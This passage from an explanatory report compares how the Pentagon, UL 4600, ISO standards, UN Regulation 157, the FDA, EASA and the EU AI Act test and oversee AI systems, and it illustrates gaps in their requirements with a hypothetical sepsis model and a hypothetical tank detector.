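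The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Its accuracy and robustness duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft either, because the EU intends to write similar duties into its laws for those industries.

### The five requirements side by side

| Standard | Stated operating domain | Tests outside training conditions | Independent assessment | Monitor or fallback | Checks after deployment | Binding? |
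|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon guidebook | Yes | Yes, including worst cases | Government testers | Where feasible | Yes | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Realistic conditions and opponents | Senior Pentagon officials | Weapon must stop or ask for orders | New tests after changes | Yes, but officials can waive reviews |
| UL 4600 | Yes | Developer must justify its evidence | Yes, but can be in-house | Yes | Yes | No |
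| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Yes, including a search for unknown hazards | Mostly internal | Where needed | Yes | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes | Set road and track tests | Government authority | Yes | Yes | Where countries apply it |
| FDA clearance | Intended use | Depends on the product | FDA | Depends on the product | Mainly reports of serious problems | Yes, for devices it covers |
| EASA guidance | Yes | Yes, within the domain | EASA | Where needed | Yes | Not yet |
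| EU AI Act | Intended purpose | No set test | Depends on the product | Suggested | Yes | From 2027 or 2028 |

An "intended use" is usually vaguer than an operating domain. For example, "adult hospital patients" describes who a model is for, but not how common sepsis is among them or how quickly their doctors order antibiotics.

### A sepsis model and a tank detector

Suppose a company wants to sell a sepsis model like Epic's first version in both America and Europe. For FDA clearance, the company would have to state the model's intended use and show that it performs about as well as an authorised product. If the company wanted hospitals to retrain the model, it would need a change plan. In Europe, an outside body would probably assess the model as a medical device, and the AI Act would also require the company to publish the model's accuracy and use suitable data.

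The model could meet all of these requirements and still rank patients no better than chance before doctors act, as Epic's first version did at Michigan. The general rules don't require a company to report accuracy for that period separately. A careful reviewer would ask for it, and the Michigan research makes that more likely, but the reviewer has to know about the problem.

A retrained model could also pass the AUROC test in its change plan and then miss many cases because a hospital copied another hospital's alert threshold. The plan would have to require a local check of the threshold too. If a system keeps learning after sale, the AI Act requires its developers to deal with feedback loops. With sepsis alerts, for example, successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

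The hypothetical vehicle detector from the first section works well in the desert and badly in snow. If it only draws boxes on an analyst's screen, the directive's senior reviews don't apply, because a person still chooses the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to include software that selects targets and decides when to strike. That definition would cover more targeting software, but probably not a detector that leaves those decisions to people.

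If the Army put the same detector in a drone that attacked tanks without human approval, the senior reviews would normally apply. Officials would have to confirm that the drone had been tested under realistic conditions and against an enemy that hides its tanks. They could still approve it with too little testing in snow if planners expected a desert war. That would be reasonable for the desert, provided that the approval stated the limit and commanders respected it in any later war somewhere cold.

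The guidebook would be the most likely to expose the weakness, because testers following it are expected to compare the data with the mission and look for the worst case. But if the contract required only 85% accuracy on a representative set of images, the detector would pass with its 89.5% on the developers' mostly desert images. A tester who followed the guidebook would object, but a programme manager in a hurry could overrule the objection without breaking any rule.
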